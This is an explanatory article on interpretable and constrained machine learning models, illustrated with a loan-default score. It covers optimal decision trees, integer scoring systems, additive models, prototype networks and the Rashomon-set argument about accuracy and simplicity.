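# Interpreting and constraining machine learning models

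## What does it mean to interpret a model, to constrain it, or to study its outcomes?

Machine learning means fitting functions to data. The fitted function, called a model, turns inputs into a prediction, a score or text. Lenders use models to decide who gets a loan, some American courts use them to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again, and every chatbot runs on one. People who depend on a model usually want to know how it will behave before it does any harm. They can interpret it, which means making its workings understandable to a person, or constrain it, which means ruling out unacceptable functions in advance. An outcome study examines the decisions people made with the model and what happened afterwards.

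### A score for loans

A model that estimates whether a borrower will default can introduce most of the vocabulary. Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, built one from 1,347,681 loans that began between June 2007 and December 2018, just under 20% of which ended in default. Its ten input variables, the measured quantities that describe a loan and its borrower, are income, the ratio of debt to income, loan size, a credit-bureau score (FICO), two variables about employment, loan purpose, home ownership, state and zip code. Its output is the estimated probability of default, a number between 0 and 1. The model computes this output from the sum of many small decision trees. Each tree applies a few yes-or-no tests to the input variables and ends in a number. Training adds the trees one at a time, so that each new tree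 reduces the error left by the earlier ones.

The loss measures that error. A simple choice is the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome, counting default as 1 and repayment as 0. If the model outputs 0.2 for a loan that later defaults, the loss on that loan is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64; an output of 0.8 would have given a loss of 0.04. Training searches for a function with a small average loss on the training data, which here are past loans whose outcomes the lender knows.

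A function can fit the quirks of its training data and perform badly on new data, so developers evaluate it on test data not used in training. Loans are naturally split by date. In *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, Koklev (2025) trained models to predict default on 829,347 loans that the platform Lending Club issued from 2007 to 2015 and tested them on 225,277 loans from 2017 and 2018, leaving out 2016 to separate the two periods.

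A good test score describes a model's performance only during the test period. Distribution shift is any change, between training and use, in the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes. It is called covariate shift if only the mix of applicants changes and the same kind of borrower still defaults at the same rate, as *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026) explains for credit scorecards. In a recession, the relation between inputs and outcomes changes, and a borrower with an unchanged file becomes more likely to default.

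Rahman and Tabassum measured the effect by training one model on loans issued before 2010 and then freezing it, while retraining another every year on loans from the three preceding years. They scored both by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen defaulter gets a higher risk estimate than a randomly chosen repayer, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Averaged over 2010 to 2018, the frozen model reached 0.608 and the retrained one 0.661. Some of that gap may be due to the retrained models probably having learned from far more loans, but the frozen model's ranking did get worse after 2012, as one would expect from a shift. Borrowers can also cause a shift themselves. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, points out that people can improve their debt ratio by asking for a higher credit limit and spending as before, which doesn't make them any more able to repay.

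### Why interpretability has no single definition

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, call a machine learning system interpretable to the extent that it can be explained or presented to a person in terms they understand. The definition doesn't specify which person, which terms, or how to tell whether the explanation worked. Lipton found that researchers wanted interpretability for different reasons, including trust, fairness and clues about causes, and that they attributed it to very different properties of models. On Lipton's account, these reasons all involve a gap between a model's score on test data and the consequences of using it in the world. Doshi-Velez and Kim call this gap incompleteness. For example, a lender may want a fair model but have a notion of fairness too abstract to write into the loss.

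Researchers disagree about whether a general definition of interpretability is possible. Rudin (2018), in *Please Stop Explaining Black Box Models for High-Stakes Decisions*, holds that it is not, because interpretability is specific to a domain. Using only five variables makes a model easy to read when they are quantities such as income and debt, but not when they are pixels in a photograph. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) instead treats interpretability as mainly a property of a model's form, regardless of the data or the reader's knowledge of the field. The two views lead to different conclusions if someone replaces the names of the loan model's ten variables with codes. The model's form stays the same, but a loan officer can no longer tell whether any part of it makes sense.

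Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, try to put the reader into the mathematics. Let m be the model, h the reasoning of a particular person, and τ a translation from the model's symbols into that person's terms. The model is interpretable to that person if

τ(m(x)) = h(τ(x)) for every input x.

In words, running the model and translating its answer gives the same result as translating the input and working out the answer oneself. If the equation holds for only some inputs, the model is partly interpretable. Checking every possible input is infeasible, because a hundred yes-or-no variables already allow 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, about 10³⁰. The check would also be incomplete, because a person might predict every output without knowing how the model arrives at it. A later paper, *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*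 (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026), therefore adds three conditions. The model should keep only the information that its task needs, its variables should mean what they mean to the user, and it should belong to a class of functions that the user can reason about.

This remains a proposal, and *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) still lists the formal conditions that make a model interpretable as an open question. Usage is also inconsistent outside the theory. In the interviews for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), 10 of 15 participants took interpretability to mean understanding the model itself, including its internals. ISO/IEC (2025), a technical specification from two international standards bodies, notes that the field's terms are inconsistent and chooses "explainability" as the umbrella term.

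### Three senses of transparency, and three ways to test a claim

Lipton responded by splitting the idea up. A model is *simulatable* if a person can take the inputs and the model's parameters, the numbers set during training, and work through every step to the prediction in reasonable time. A points card with five variables is simulatable, but a sum of several hundred trees is not, even though a person could follow any one of the trees. Simulatability depends on a model's size as much as its type, so Lipton denies that linear models or decision trees are inherently readable. A linear model with thousands of terms can be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

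A model is *decomposable* if each input, parameter and calculation has a plain meaning. In a linear loan score, the weight on the debt ratio would show how strongly debt is associated with default. Lipton warns that such readings are fragile. In a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model includes variables for old age or weak immunity. The weight on debt could change sign in the same way if income were added to the loan model.

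The remaining sense, *algorithmic transparency*, concerns the learning procedure. Mathematicians can prove that training a linear model leads to a unique solution, even on data nobody has seen yet, but they have no such guarantee for deep neural networks. Researchers still sort models by these senses. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), for example, limits the depth of its decision trees to keep them simulatable.

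Calling a model simulatable is a claim about people, and Doshi-Velez and Kim describe how to test such claims. In the most demanding test, experts do the real task. For the loan score, that could mean giving lawyers actual files and measuring whether the model's explanations help them find cases of discrimination. The test should also compare the model's explanations with those written by other people, since the model's would replace them.

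A less demanding test gives lay people a simplified task. They might see a loan file and an explanation, then predict the model's output or say what change to the file would alter it. The least demanding test involves no human subjects. The researcher picks a proxy, such as the number of leaves in a tree, and shows that a new method produces trees with fewer leaves. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this test most appropriate once experiments with human subjects have shown that the class of models is understandable, and they leave open which proxies suit which applications.

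Researchers seldom test interpretability with people. Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, collected 18,254 papers by keyword and found that 128, or 0.7%, included any form of human study. A keyword search will miss some studies, and a paper on a faster algorithm may not need a human study. Still, with a figure this low, most claims of interpretability must rest on a proxy or on the researcher's own judgement.

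### Constraints on form, behaviour and aggregate results

A constraint is a requirement with a stated level that an acceptable model must meet. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, write the general problem as minimising a loss subject to g ≤ ε, where g measures some property of the model and ε is the level. A model whose g exceeds ε is unacceptable, however small its loss. Because the level is explicit, anyone who can measure g can check whether the developer kept to it. A penalty instead adds g to the loss with a fixed weight, so training may produce a model with a higher g in return for better predictions.

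For the loan score, constraints can apply to quite different things:

- *Form*: the model uses at most five input variables.
- *Behaviour*: if two applications are identical except that one has a higher debt ratio, the model never gives that one the lower risk. This property is monotonicity. Koklev imposes it with a sign for each variable, plus for debt and minus for the FICO score, and leaves a variable free where the economic evidence is ambiguous.
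- *Aggregate results*: among people who go on to repay, the share that the model wrongly flags as too risky differs between men and women by at most two percentage points.

These properties do not hold up equally well once the model is in use. The number of variables in a model stays the same when the applicants change. A rule about debt also continues to hold if the model's structure enforces it for every possible input, but not necessarily if the developer only checked it on a sample. Equal error rates depend on both the model and the population, so they can change when the population does. Ramirez and colleagues caution that a constraint satisfied on training data need not hold on new data, and distribution shift makes such failures especially likely for averages over groups.

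### A readable model as a constrained model

Interpretation and constraint meet in an idea that Rudin has defended for years. Rudin describes an interpretable model as one "constrained in model form" so that it is useful to someone or respects what experts know about the domain. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, turn this into their first principle and write it as an optimisation problem. With n training cases z₁, …, zₙ and a class F of candidate models, the task is to find the f in F that minimises

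(1/n) Σᵢ Loss(f, zᵢ) + C · Complexity(f), subject to the requirements of the domain.

The paper's term for the complexity part is "interpretability penalty", and it need not measure size. The constant C sets how much accuracy a simpler model is worth. Suppose f is a decision tree, the loss is the share of loans it gets wrong, complexity is its number of leaves, and C is 0.01. An extra leaf is then justified only if it corrects at least one loan in a hundred, or 100 loans out of 10,000. Doubling C gives a smaller tree, and setting it to zero lets the tree grow for as long as the fit improves. The developer can choose C by trying several values on held-out data or by asking users what trade-off they would accept.

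The formula has a soft part and a hard part. *Interpretable Machine Learning*, a set of lecture slides by Rudin, Barnett and colleagues, summarizes the soft part as "be sparse if it doesn't sacrifice accuracy" and the hard part as "be sparse". Researchers disagree about how often sparsity sacrifices accuracy.

Rudin and colleagues acknowledge that solving the problem does not guarantee a model that people can read, and they expect developers to revise the definition of complexity several times with experts in the field. Rudin places models on a spectrum. At one end, a person can see how all the variables act together. At the other, the model satisfies a light restriction, such as monotonicity, but is otherwise as complicated as before. The loan score with its many trees could satisfy the rule about debt and still be an opaque model, meaning one too complicated, or too secret, for a person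 to follow. So a readable model, whose whole computation a person can follow, is always constrained, but many constrained models are unreadable. For opaque models, some researchers rely instead on a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after training.

### What an outcome study examines

An outcome study examines decisions and their results, such as who got a loan, who repaid, and how approval and default rates compare between groups. It needs no access to the formula. Rahman and Tabassum's yearly check is an example. Besides checking the ranking, they compared predicted probabilities with actual default rates and found that the frozen model was off by 3.5 percentage points on average.

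Suppose a lender suspects that its scoring model is too lenient with heavily indebted applicants. To interpret the model, an analyst would hold the other nine variables fixed, raise the debt ratio step by step and look for a point where the estimated risk falls. To constrain the model, a developer would retrain it so that the estimated risk could never fall as the debt ratio alone rises, without needing to know whether it did in the old model. To study the model's outcomes, the lender would compare how many of its heavily indebted borrowers defaulted with how many the model had predicted would default.

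That last comparison can't be made for rejected applicants, because nobody observes whether they would have repaid. Rahman and Tabassum's data, like most of its kind, covers only granted loans. Credit analysts call estimating the missing outcomes reject inference. *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) mentions one method that estimates the missing labels to reduce the resulting bias, but does not infer them itself. Outcomes also arrive late, since a borrower can default years after the decision. A behavioural test avoids this delay by scoring a model's outputs on prepared inputs, but its value depends on how closely those inputs resemble real use.

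### Neural networks and language models

A neural network is a model built from layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed non-linear function. The outputs become the next layer's inputs. The weights are the network's parameters. Training adjusts them in small steps to lower the loss, and they normally stay fixed afterwards. The numbers that the neurons compute for a particular input are called activations, and they change with every input. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how, in a network for images, early layers may come to detect edges and later ones faces, without a programmer having specified either. Even a small loan-scoring network with ten inputs, two layers of 100 neurons and one output would have 11,100 unlabelled connection weights.

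A large language model is a large neural network that works on text. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. Most current models use a design called the transformer, whose attention mechanism lets the computation at one token draw on relevant earlier tokens. The output is a probability for every token that could come next, and in the main phase of training the loss is small when the model gave a high probability to the token that actually followed. To write, the system picks a token using those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again. Developers then train the model further to follow instructions and to refuse some of them. Nobody can read such a model in full, as one can read a points card, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says the inner workings of these models "remain poorly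 understood". It also describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that pre-release test results do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in practice.

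## How are models built that a person can read in full?

A readable model must be simple in form and small, and it must be trained to be accurate within those limits. For tables of data, such as loan files, the main forms are decision trees, rule lists, scoring systems, and additive models. For images, some researchers build networks that compare a new image with stored examples, but a person can read only part of such a network.

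### Decision trees and rule lists

A person can use a single decision tree as a flow chart. A loan officer starts at the top, answers one question at a time (is the debt ratio above 40%? is the FICO score below 650?) and ends at a leaf, which holds the prediction. A rule list is a one-sided tree, such as "if the FICO score is below 600, predict default; otherwise, if the debt ratio is above 50%, predict default; otherwise, predict repayment."

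To understand one prediction, the reader needs only the path to one leaf. Checking the whole model means reading every leaf, and a tree that is d questions deep can have 2ᵈ leaves, which is 8 for three questions and 256 for eight. Researchers therefore usually measure readability by the number of leaves. *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (Babbar, McTavish et al., 2025) cites studies in which people found trees with fewer leaves easier to understand. One of those studies also found that people preferred deep trees to shallow ones with the same number of leaves.

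The usual way to fit a tree, in programs such as CART and C4.5, is greedy. The program tries every possible question at the top, keeps the one that best separates defaulters from repayers, and repeats this within each of the two resulting groups. One measure of separation is entropy,

H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p),

where p is the share of defaulters in a group. Entropy is zero when a group contains only one kind of borrower and highest when the two kinds are equally common, so the program picks the question that leaves the lowest average entropy. It may prune the finished tree, but it never goes back to replace a bad question near the top.

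A greedy program, which chooses one question at a time, can fail badly when variables matter only in combination. Suppose that borrowers default if they are self-employed or have a mortgage, but not if both are true, and that all four combinations are equally common. Half of the self-employed default, and so do half of the employees, so asking only about employment doesn't help predict defaults. The same is true of asking only about mortgages. The program therefore finds no gain in either question, although the two answers together predict the outcome of every loan.

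Rudin and colleagues compare two decision trees on Monk 2, a classic test dataset. The greedy algorithm CART produced a tree with 16 leaves that classified 69.44% of the test cases correctly, while an optimal tree had 9 leaves and reached 73.15%. The accuracy gap is usually smaller. Babbar and colleagues report an average gap of one to two percentage points between greedy and optimal trees, and gaps of up to ten points on some datasets.

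### How a program can find the best tree without trying them all

Optimal methods begin with an explicit objective. Lin, Zhong and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees*, presented an algorithm called GOSDT, which in its basic version looks for the tree that minimises

(share of training cases misclassified) + λ · (number of leaves).

Here λ is the constant C from the previous section. At 0.01, a leaf again costs as much as 100 errors among 10,000 loans.

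There are too many possible decision trees to test them all. Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026) cite a calculation in *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* that puts the number at about 8.4 × 10¹⁸ for just 20 yes-or-no variables and a depth of four. Finding the best tree is also NP-hard, which means that the computing time of every known algorithm grows extremely fast with the size of the problem in the worst case. In practice, GOSDT avoids most of the work by using branch and bound, a technique that builds trees piece by piece and abandons a partial tree once it can prove that nothing grown from it will beat the best tree found so far.

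Suppose the best tree so far has five leaves and misclassifies 20% of the loans, so its objective is 0.20 + 5 × 0.01 = 0.25. The program then reaches a partial tree with eight leaves. It has fixed some of them, meaning it will not split them further, and these fixed leaves misclassify 18% of all loans. Even if further questions sorted the remaining loans perfectly, the finished tree would have at least eight leaves and an objective of at least 0.18 + 8 × 0.01 = 0.26. This is higher than 0.25, so the program can discard every tree grown from this one without building it.

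Because of the penalty on each leaf, GOSDT can stop splitting a leaf that misclassifies 100 loans or fewer. GOSDT also reuses its results. A question about debt followed by one about the FICO score can select the same loans as the two questions in reverse order. GOSDT identifies a subproblem by the loans in it, so it solves that subproblem only once.

Many of these ideas come from CORELS, an algorithm that finds optimal rule lists by choosing and ordering rules from a set prepared in advance. Lin and colleagues write that it takes less than a minute on problems that might have taken earlier methods weeks, months or years. For yes-or-no variables, *Optimal Sparse Decision Trees* (Hu, Rudin and Seltzer, 2019) extended the approach from rule lists to trees, which have a much larger search space.

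Variables such as income are harder to handle because a question can use any threshold. If 10,000 borrowers all have different incomes, there are 9,999 places to divide them. GOSDT can turn each possible division into a separate yes-or-no variable, which keeps the result optimal but makes the search far larger. Some earlier programs considered only thresholds between neighbouring cases with different outcomes. Lin and colleagues constructed a dataset on which this shortcut lowers the best possible training accuracy from 93.5% to 92.2%.

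Newer algorithms can skip thresholds without such a loss. If a threshold moves past 30 loans, only those 30 change sides, so the lowest achievable number of errors changes by at most 30. Suppose the best tree that uses a given threshold makes 130 errors, and the program has already found another tree that makes 100. No threshold within 30 loans of the first can produce fewer than 100 errors, so the program skips them all. Zou, Mao and colleagues (2026) prove this rule in *A Moving-Horizon Approximate Branch-and-Reduce Method for Deep Classification Trees*.

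### The cost of exact search

Computing time is still the main unsolved problem for optimal trees. In *Anytime Optimal Decision Tree Learning with Continuous Features*, Kiossou, Schaus and Nijssen (2026) put the practical limit for a leading exact algorithm on continuous variables at a depth of three or four. That algorithm also finishes the left side of a tree before it starts on the right, so stopping it early may produce a lopsided tree that is worse than a greedy one. Kiossou and colleagues' method instead starts near the greedy tree and gradually allows more departures from it, so that a reasonable tree is available at any time and an optimal one eventually.

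The order of the search greatly affects its speed. Van der Linden, van den Bos and Demirović (2026), in *Search Strategies for Optimal Classification and Regression Trees*, compared 18 search orders within a single program. For trees that predict a quantity, the best order was more than ten times as fast as the previous state of the art. Using a larger model to guide the search can also save time. *Fast Sparse Decision Tree Optimization via Reference Ensembles* (2021) describes a version of GOSDT guided by a sum of 40 one-question trees. On two datasets, this version generally reached a given accuracy sooner than a commercial program for optimal trees.

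Other researchers give up the proof of optimality. Babbar and colleagues observed that greedy choices do the most harm near the top of a tree and little near the leaves. Their algorithm, SPLIT, therefore searches thoroughly at the top and greedily below. On bicycle rental data with a depth limit of five, SPLIT took about 10 seconds and GOSDT took about 1,000, and their trees scored about equally well.

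Zou and colleagues built trees of up to depth eight on datasets of up to 60 million cases, where none of the exact methods they tried finished in time. On 42 small datasets, where an exact solver could find the best tree of depth three, their trees' training accuracy was on average 0.58% below that of the best tree. The shortfall on the large datasets is unknown. A tree of depth eight can also have up to 256 leaves, so it's doubtful whether anyone could read it.

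Searching for a small model can take longer than fitting a large one. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, a comparison of 16 readable methods on 216 datasets, reports that methods that explicitly optimise for a sparse structure took significantly longer to train, and calls the difference an "interpretability tax".

### Scoring systems

A scoring system is a short list of conditions, each worth a whole number of points. Rudin and colleagues reproduce the following one, which helps doctors decide whom to test for obstructive sleep apnea, a disorder that interrupts breathing during sleep.

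| Condition | Points |
|---|---|
| Age 60 or over | 4 |
| Hypertension | 4 |
| Body mass index 30 or over | 2 |
| Body mass index 40 or over | 2 more |
| Female | −6 |

A patient screens positive if the total is above 1. A 65-year-old woman with hypertension and a body mass index of 28 scores 4 + 4 − 6 = 2, so she screens positive. Without hypertension she would score −2.

The card is small enough that a reader can work out its result for every possible patient. For a man, any one of the first three conditions is enough. A woman needs two of these three: age 60 or over, hypertension, and a body mass index of 40 or over. So a body mass index of 35 never changes the result for a woman, and a doctor can ask whether that makes medical sense.

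Criminologists used scoring systems as early as the 1920s, and medicine now has many. Their designers often chose the points by judgement, or fitted a statistical model and rounded its coefficients. Rounding can ruin the predictions. Rudin and colleagues give the example of a model with coefficients 5.3, 6.1, 0.31, 0.30, 0.25, 0.25, 0.24 and further small ones, which round to 5, 6 and a row of zeros. A patient who meets all five conditions with the small coefficients listed here loses 1.35 from the total, though each condition adds little alone.

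RiskSLIM, an algorithm by Ustun and Rudin, searches for the whole numbers directly. It minimises the prediction loss plus a penalty for each condition on the card, with each coefficient restricted to whole numbers in a small range, such as −10 to 10. To solve this problem, called an integer program, a solver first finds the best solution with fractional coefficients allowed. No card can have a lower total of loss and penalties than this solution, so its total is a lower bound. The solver then divides the problem, for example into cards that give hypertension at most 2 points and cards that give it at least 3. It discards any part whose lower bound is higher than the total of the best card found so far, just as GOSDT discards partial trees.

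RiskSLIM uses the logistic loss, a smooth curve that standard integer-programming solvers can't handle directly. It therefore approximates the curve from below with flat surfaces, called cutting planes, and adds more of them where the solver's answers fall. One advantage of this loss is that a total score converts directly into a probability:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(total + b)),

where b is a constant set during training. Each extra point multiplies the odds by e, or about 2.7. If b were −2.73, for example, totals of 1, 2 and 3 points would mean probabilities of about 15%, 32% and 57%. A printed card lists these conversions, so its user never needs the formula. RiskSLIM produced one such card, called 2HELPS2B, which hospitals use in intensive care when making treatment decisions about critically ill patients who may have seizures.

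Exact optimisation takes a lot of computation here too. In 2021, Rudin and colleagues estimated that the best methods could handle thousands of cases and tens of variables within an hour. That is slow for a doctor who wants to look at a card, object to a row and try again. A quicker method rounds the coefficients one at a time, testing each up and down, and then readjusts them one by one. It doesn't prove that the result is the best card, and it works poorly with extra requirements, such as a limit on false alarms.

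A card becomes unreadable if it has too many rows. For example, a separate condition for every year of age would fill a page. A card also cannot express the combined effect of two conditions unless its designer adds a row for the combination.

### Additive models

A generalized additive model, or GAM, has a curve for each variable instead of a few points. Its formula is

g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ).

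For the loan score, E[y] is the probability of default, β₀ is a constant, and f₁ to fₚ are the curves for the p input variables. The link function g converts a probability into log-odds, log(probability / (1 − probability)), so the sum can take any value. If the curves consist of a few steps with whole-number heights, the model is a scoring system.

The reader sees one plot per variable and can read off what each contributes to a prediction. Suppose β₀ is −1.4, a default probability of about 20%. For one applicant, the debt curve adds 0.6, the FICO curve subtracts 0.3, the income curve adds 0.1 and the others add nothing. The total is −1.0, or a probability of 27%. This breakdown is exact because the model makes its prediction by adding these terms. The terms add up in log-odds, not probabilities, so the same 0.6 would raise a risk of 20% to 31%, but a risk of 50% to 65%.

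The explainable boosting machine (EBM), developed at Microsoft Research, learns such curves with small decision trees. Liyanage and Thayasivam (2025) describe the procedure in *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability*. Training starts with flat curves. The program fits a small tree to the errors of the current predictions, using only the first variable, say the debt ratio. It adds a fraction of the tree's output to the debt curve, updates the predictions and moves on to the next variable. After the last variable, it returns to the first and continues for many rounds.

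Each tree uses only one variable, so the program can add up all the trees for debt and store the sum as a single step-shaped curve. To make the curves more stable, it averages them over several runs on different subsamples of the data. In Liyanage and Thayasivam's tests on three standard datasets, training with the default settings took between 22 seconds and just under eight minutes.

Lipton's warning about the weights of a linear model also applies to these curves when variables are correlated. If a loan file contains the debt ratio twice, under two names, the data determine only the sum of the two curves. One curve could rise by any amount and the other fall by the same amount without changing any prediction, so one plot might even suggest that debt makes default less likely. An EBM reduces this risk by taking small steps with each variable in turn, which divides the effect about equally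 between the two. Each plot then shows only about half the effect of debt, and a reader who looks at just one will underestimate it.

Liyanage and Thayasivam's experiment with census data may show something similar. They trained one EBM to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year, then chose a second EBM's settings partly to reduce the difference between the shares of men and women predicted to earn that much. The average size of sex's contribution fell from 0.44 to 0.14, while the AUC hardly changed (0.929 and 0.928), plausibly because other variables carry much of the same information. If so, we can't tell from either model's plot how much a person's sex matters for income.

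Even an accurate plot may be hard to put into words. *FlagGAM* (Zhao and Welsch, 2026) therefore builds an additive classification model from simple thresholds, with at most one low and one high threshold for each numerical variable. In a test on records of patients with a liver disease, 35% of all patients had reached the final stage, compared with 58% of those who met the model's rule of a bilirubin level of at least 5.94 mg/dL. A doctor can remember such a rule, but it is cruder than a curve because it does not distinguish a level of 1 from a level of 5, even though the normal range ends at 1.2.

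A sum of curves also cannot represent variables that matter only in combination. In the earlier example of self-employment and mortgages, both curves would be flat. EBMs therefore include a few terms for pairs of variables, displayed as heat maps. Ten variables form 45 pairs and 120 triples, and the standard method for selecting these terms considers only pairs.

In *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models*, Jia, Singh and colleagues (2026) use an opaque model, a neural network pretrained on artificial tables, to search for larger combinations of variables. They apply the network to a dataset, hide many different combinations of its inputs to find which variables act jointly, and pass the most frequent sets to an EBM. On small datasets with fewer than ten variables, the resulting EBMs ranked higher on average than those with the standard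 selection. High-order interactions are still a problem for the reader, though, because a term with three variables does not fit on a flat plot, and the plots that summarise an EBM leave such terms out.

### Networks that compare images with prototypes

Trees, cards and curves rely on variables that mean something individually, which a single pixel does not. Case-based models instead justify a prediction by pointing to similar examples. ProtoPNet, published in 2019, does this with parts of images, and its developers tested it on photographs of 200 bird species. An explanation might be that a bird is a clay-colored sparrow because its head and wing bars look like those in particular training photographs.

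Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, divide the model into three components. The first is an ordinary image network, which converts the photograph into a grid of vectors, or lists of numbers, each describing one region. The next layer stores the prototypes, which are vectors of the same kind. It compares each prototype with every region and keeps the highest similarity:

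similarity score of prototype j = max over all regions r of sim(pⱼ, zᵣ),

where pⱼ is the prototype and zᵣ is the vector for region r. The last layer multiplies these scores by weights, adds them up for each species and converts the totals into probabilities. During training, the program also moves each prototype to the nearest vector from a training photograph of the same species. That gives the reader a real patch of an image to look at.

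The last step is much like a large scoring system. The original model had ten prototypes for each species, or 2,000 in all. The vectors come from a deep network that nobody can read, so a ProtoPNet is only partly readable, and its explanations depend on whether the network's similarity score matches what a person would call similar. The score is computed from two vectors, but the reader sees two patches of photographs. The reader may see matching wing bars when the vectors are close because of the lighting or the background, and the patches alone don't show which feature produced the score. Donnelly and colleagues acknowledge that the model may treat cases as similar that are not meaningfully related.

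They see it as an advantage that users can spot such cases, but correcting them by retraining can take days. Their alternative freezes the image network and the prototypes and looks for many sets of last-layer weights that work about equally well. A user can then reject a prototype, such as one that responds to text printed on a medical scan, and within seconds either receive a model without it or learn that removing it would reduce accuracy. Preparing these sets of weights took less than 20 minutes in each of 18 tests. The method changes only how much each prototype counts. The similarity scores still come from the frozen network, so a prototype that matches the wrong things will keep doing so until someone removes it.

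Making the vectors themselves readable is an unsolved problem for both images and text. Some researchers train networks to represent concepts that people have named in advance. Others have added prototypes to recurrent networks, an older design for text and other sequences. But a reader still has to trust that two passages with similar vectors are alike in a way that matters.

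## Does a readable model predict less accurately?

All the methods in the previous section restrict a model's form, and a restriction can rule out the most accurate function. The loss in accuracy depends on the data. The best readable models lose very little on loan files and health surveys but can lose a lot on precise physical measurements.

### Breiman's Occam dilemma

In a 2001 paper, the statistician Leo Breiman described two cultures in statistics. Data modellers write down an equation for how nature produced the data and estimate its coefficients. Algorithmic modellers look for any function that predicts well on new data. Breiman preferred the algorithmic approach, but he wrote that "accuracy generally requires more complex prediction methods" and called the conflict between accuracy and simplicity the Occam dilemma. He gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction.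 His own random forests, which combine many trees, predicted better but were impossible to interpret.

The same paper introduced the Rashomon effect, in which many different models often have about the same error on the same data. The name comes from a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. Breiman used the effect to argue against the data modellers, since two statisticians could fit different equations to one dataset, find that both equations pass the usual checks, and come to different conclusions about nature.

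*Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) uses the Rashomon effect to argue against Breiman's own dilemma. If many models are about equally accurate, some of them are likely to be simple. Rudin also suspects that Breiman used "simple" to mean only linear models and the greedy trees of CART, a program he helped develop. A linear model has to change the predicted risk of rearrest by the same amount for every year of age, whereas a GAM can let the risk fall with age and then level off. Breiman's grade for CART's predictions also need not apply to optimal trees.

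Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scoring models at Fair Isaac, the company behind the FICO score, had told Breiman much the same at the time. He said that all his models with 27 to 36 variables did equally well on test data, and that his scorecard slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 weights. Breiman replied that this was an exception.

### From noise to a simple model

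The argument needs a definition. Let F be a class of models, L(f) the average loss of model f, and f* the model in F with the lowest loss. For a chosen margin ε, the Rashomon set is

R(F, ε) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε }.

If the best tree misclassifies 18% of loans and ε is one percentage point, the set contains every tree in the class that misclassifies at most 19%.

Rudin's argument starts with noisy data, where the inputs do not fully determine the outcome. If 100 borrowers have identical files and 20 default, no model can predict which 20. By contrast, the pixels in a photograph determine whether it shows a chair.

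Noise makes the measured loss vary more from sample to sample. If a model's true error rate is 20%, its measured rate on 1,000 loans will typically be off by about 1.3 percentage points, compared with about 0.4 points if the true rate is 2%. With noisier data, a flexible model is also more likely to fit chance patterns in the training sample and then do badly on test data. The analyst therefore chooses from a smaller class of simpler models, in which a larger share are about equally good.

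Noise also directly narrows the differences between models. Suppose one model is wrong about 2% of cases and another about 6%, and chance then reverses 30% of the outcomes. The first model's error rate becomes 0.02 × 0.7 + 0.98 × 0.3 = 30.8%, and the second's becomes 32.4%, so the gap shrinks from 4 points to 1.6. If the Rashomon set has a margin of two points, the noise brings the second model into it.

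The last step is to show that a simple model is among the many good ones. Suppose the simple models are part of a larger, complex class, and the Rashomon set of that class contains a ball, which consists of some model g and every model in the class within a distance δ of g. Distance measures how much two models' predictions differ. Suppose also that every complex model has a simple one within δ. Then some simple model lies within δ of g, so it is in the Rashomon set and its loss is at most L(f*) + ε. If the set contains four balls that don't overlap, it contains at least four simple models.

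So the argument requires enough noise to produce a large Rashomon set, and a simple class that can closely approximate the complex one. The second condition is needed because a large set of good models could contain only complex ones. Rudin accepts that the Rashomon effect may be weaker without noise, and treats image recognition and language as low-noise problems on which complex networks have performed best. The argument also proves only that an accurate simple model exists, not that it can be found quickly.

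### Evidence that readable models lose little

Rudin came to this view through practical work. From 2007 her team predicted fires and explosions in New York City's manholes, using dispatchers' typed notes and records of underground equipment that went back to the 1880s. Complex methods did no better than logistic regression, a linear model of the log-odds. Power engineers could discuss the logistic regression models, and their comments helped the team correct the data, which made the predictions more accurate.

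A more systematic study, *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues, 2026), compared ten models on the answers of 442,067 people to a 2022 American telephone health survey. The models had to identify the 5.7% who said they had ever been diagnosed with a heart attack. They included logistic regression, several kinds of tree ensemble, a neural network, an EBM and two tabular foundation models, which are networks pretrained on many other tables that can make predictions for a new table without being trained again.

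The team set a margin of 0.005 AUC in advance. They would call the EBM non-inferior to another model if the data ruled out a deficit larger than the margin, and equivalent if they also ruled out an advantage larger than the margin. They repeated the comparison with five random splits of the data and five sets of variables.

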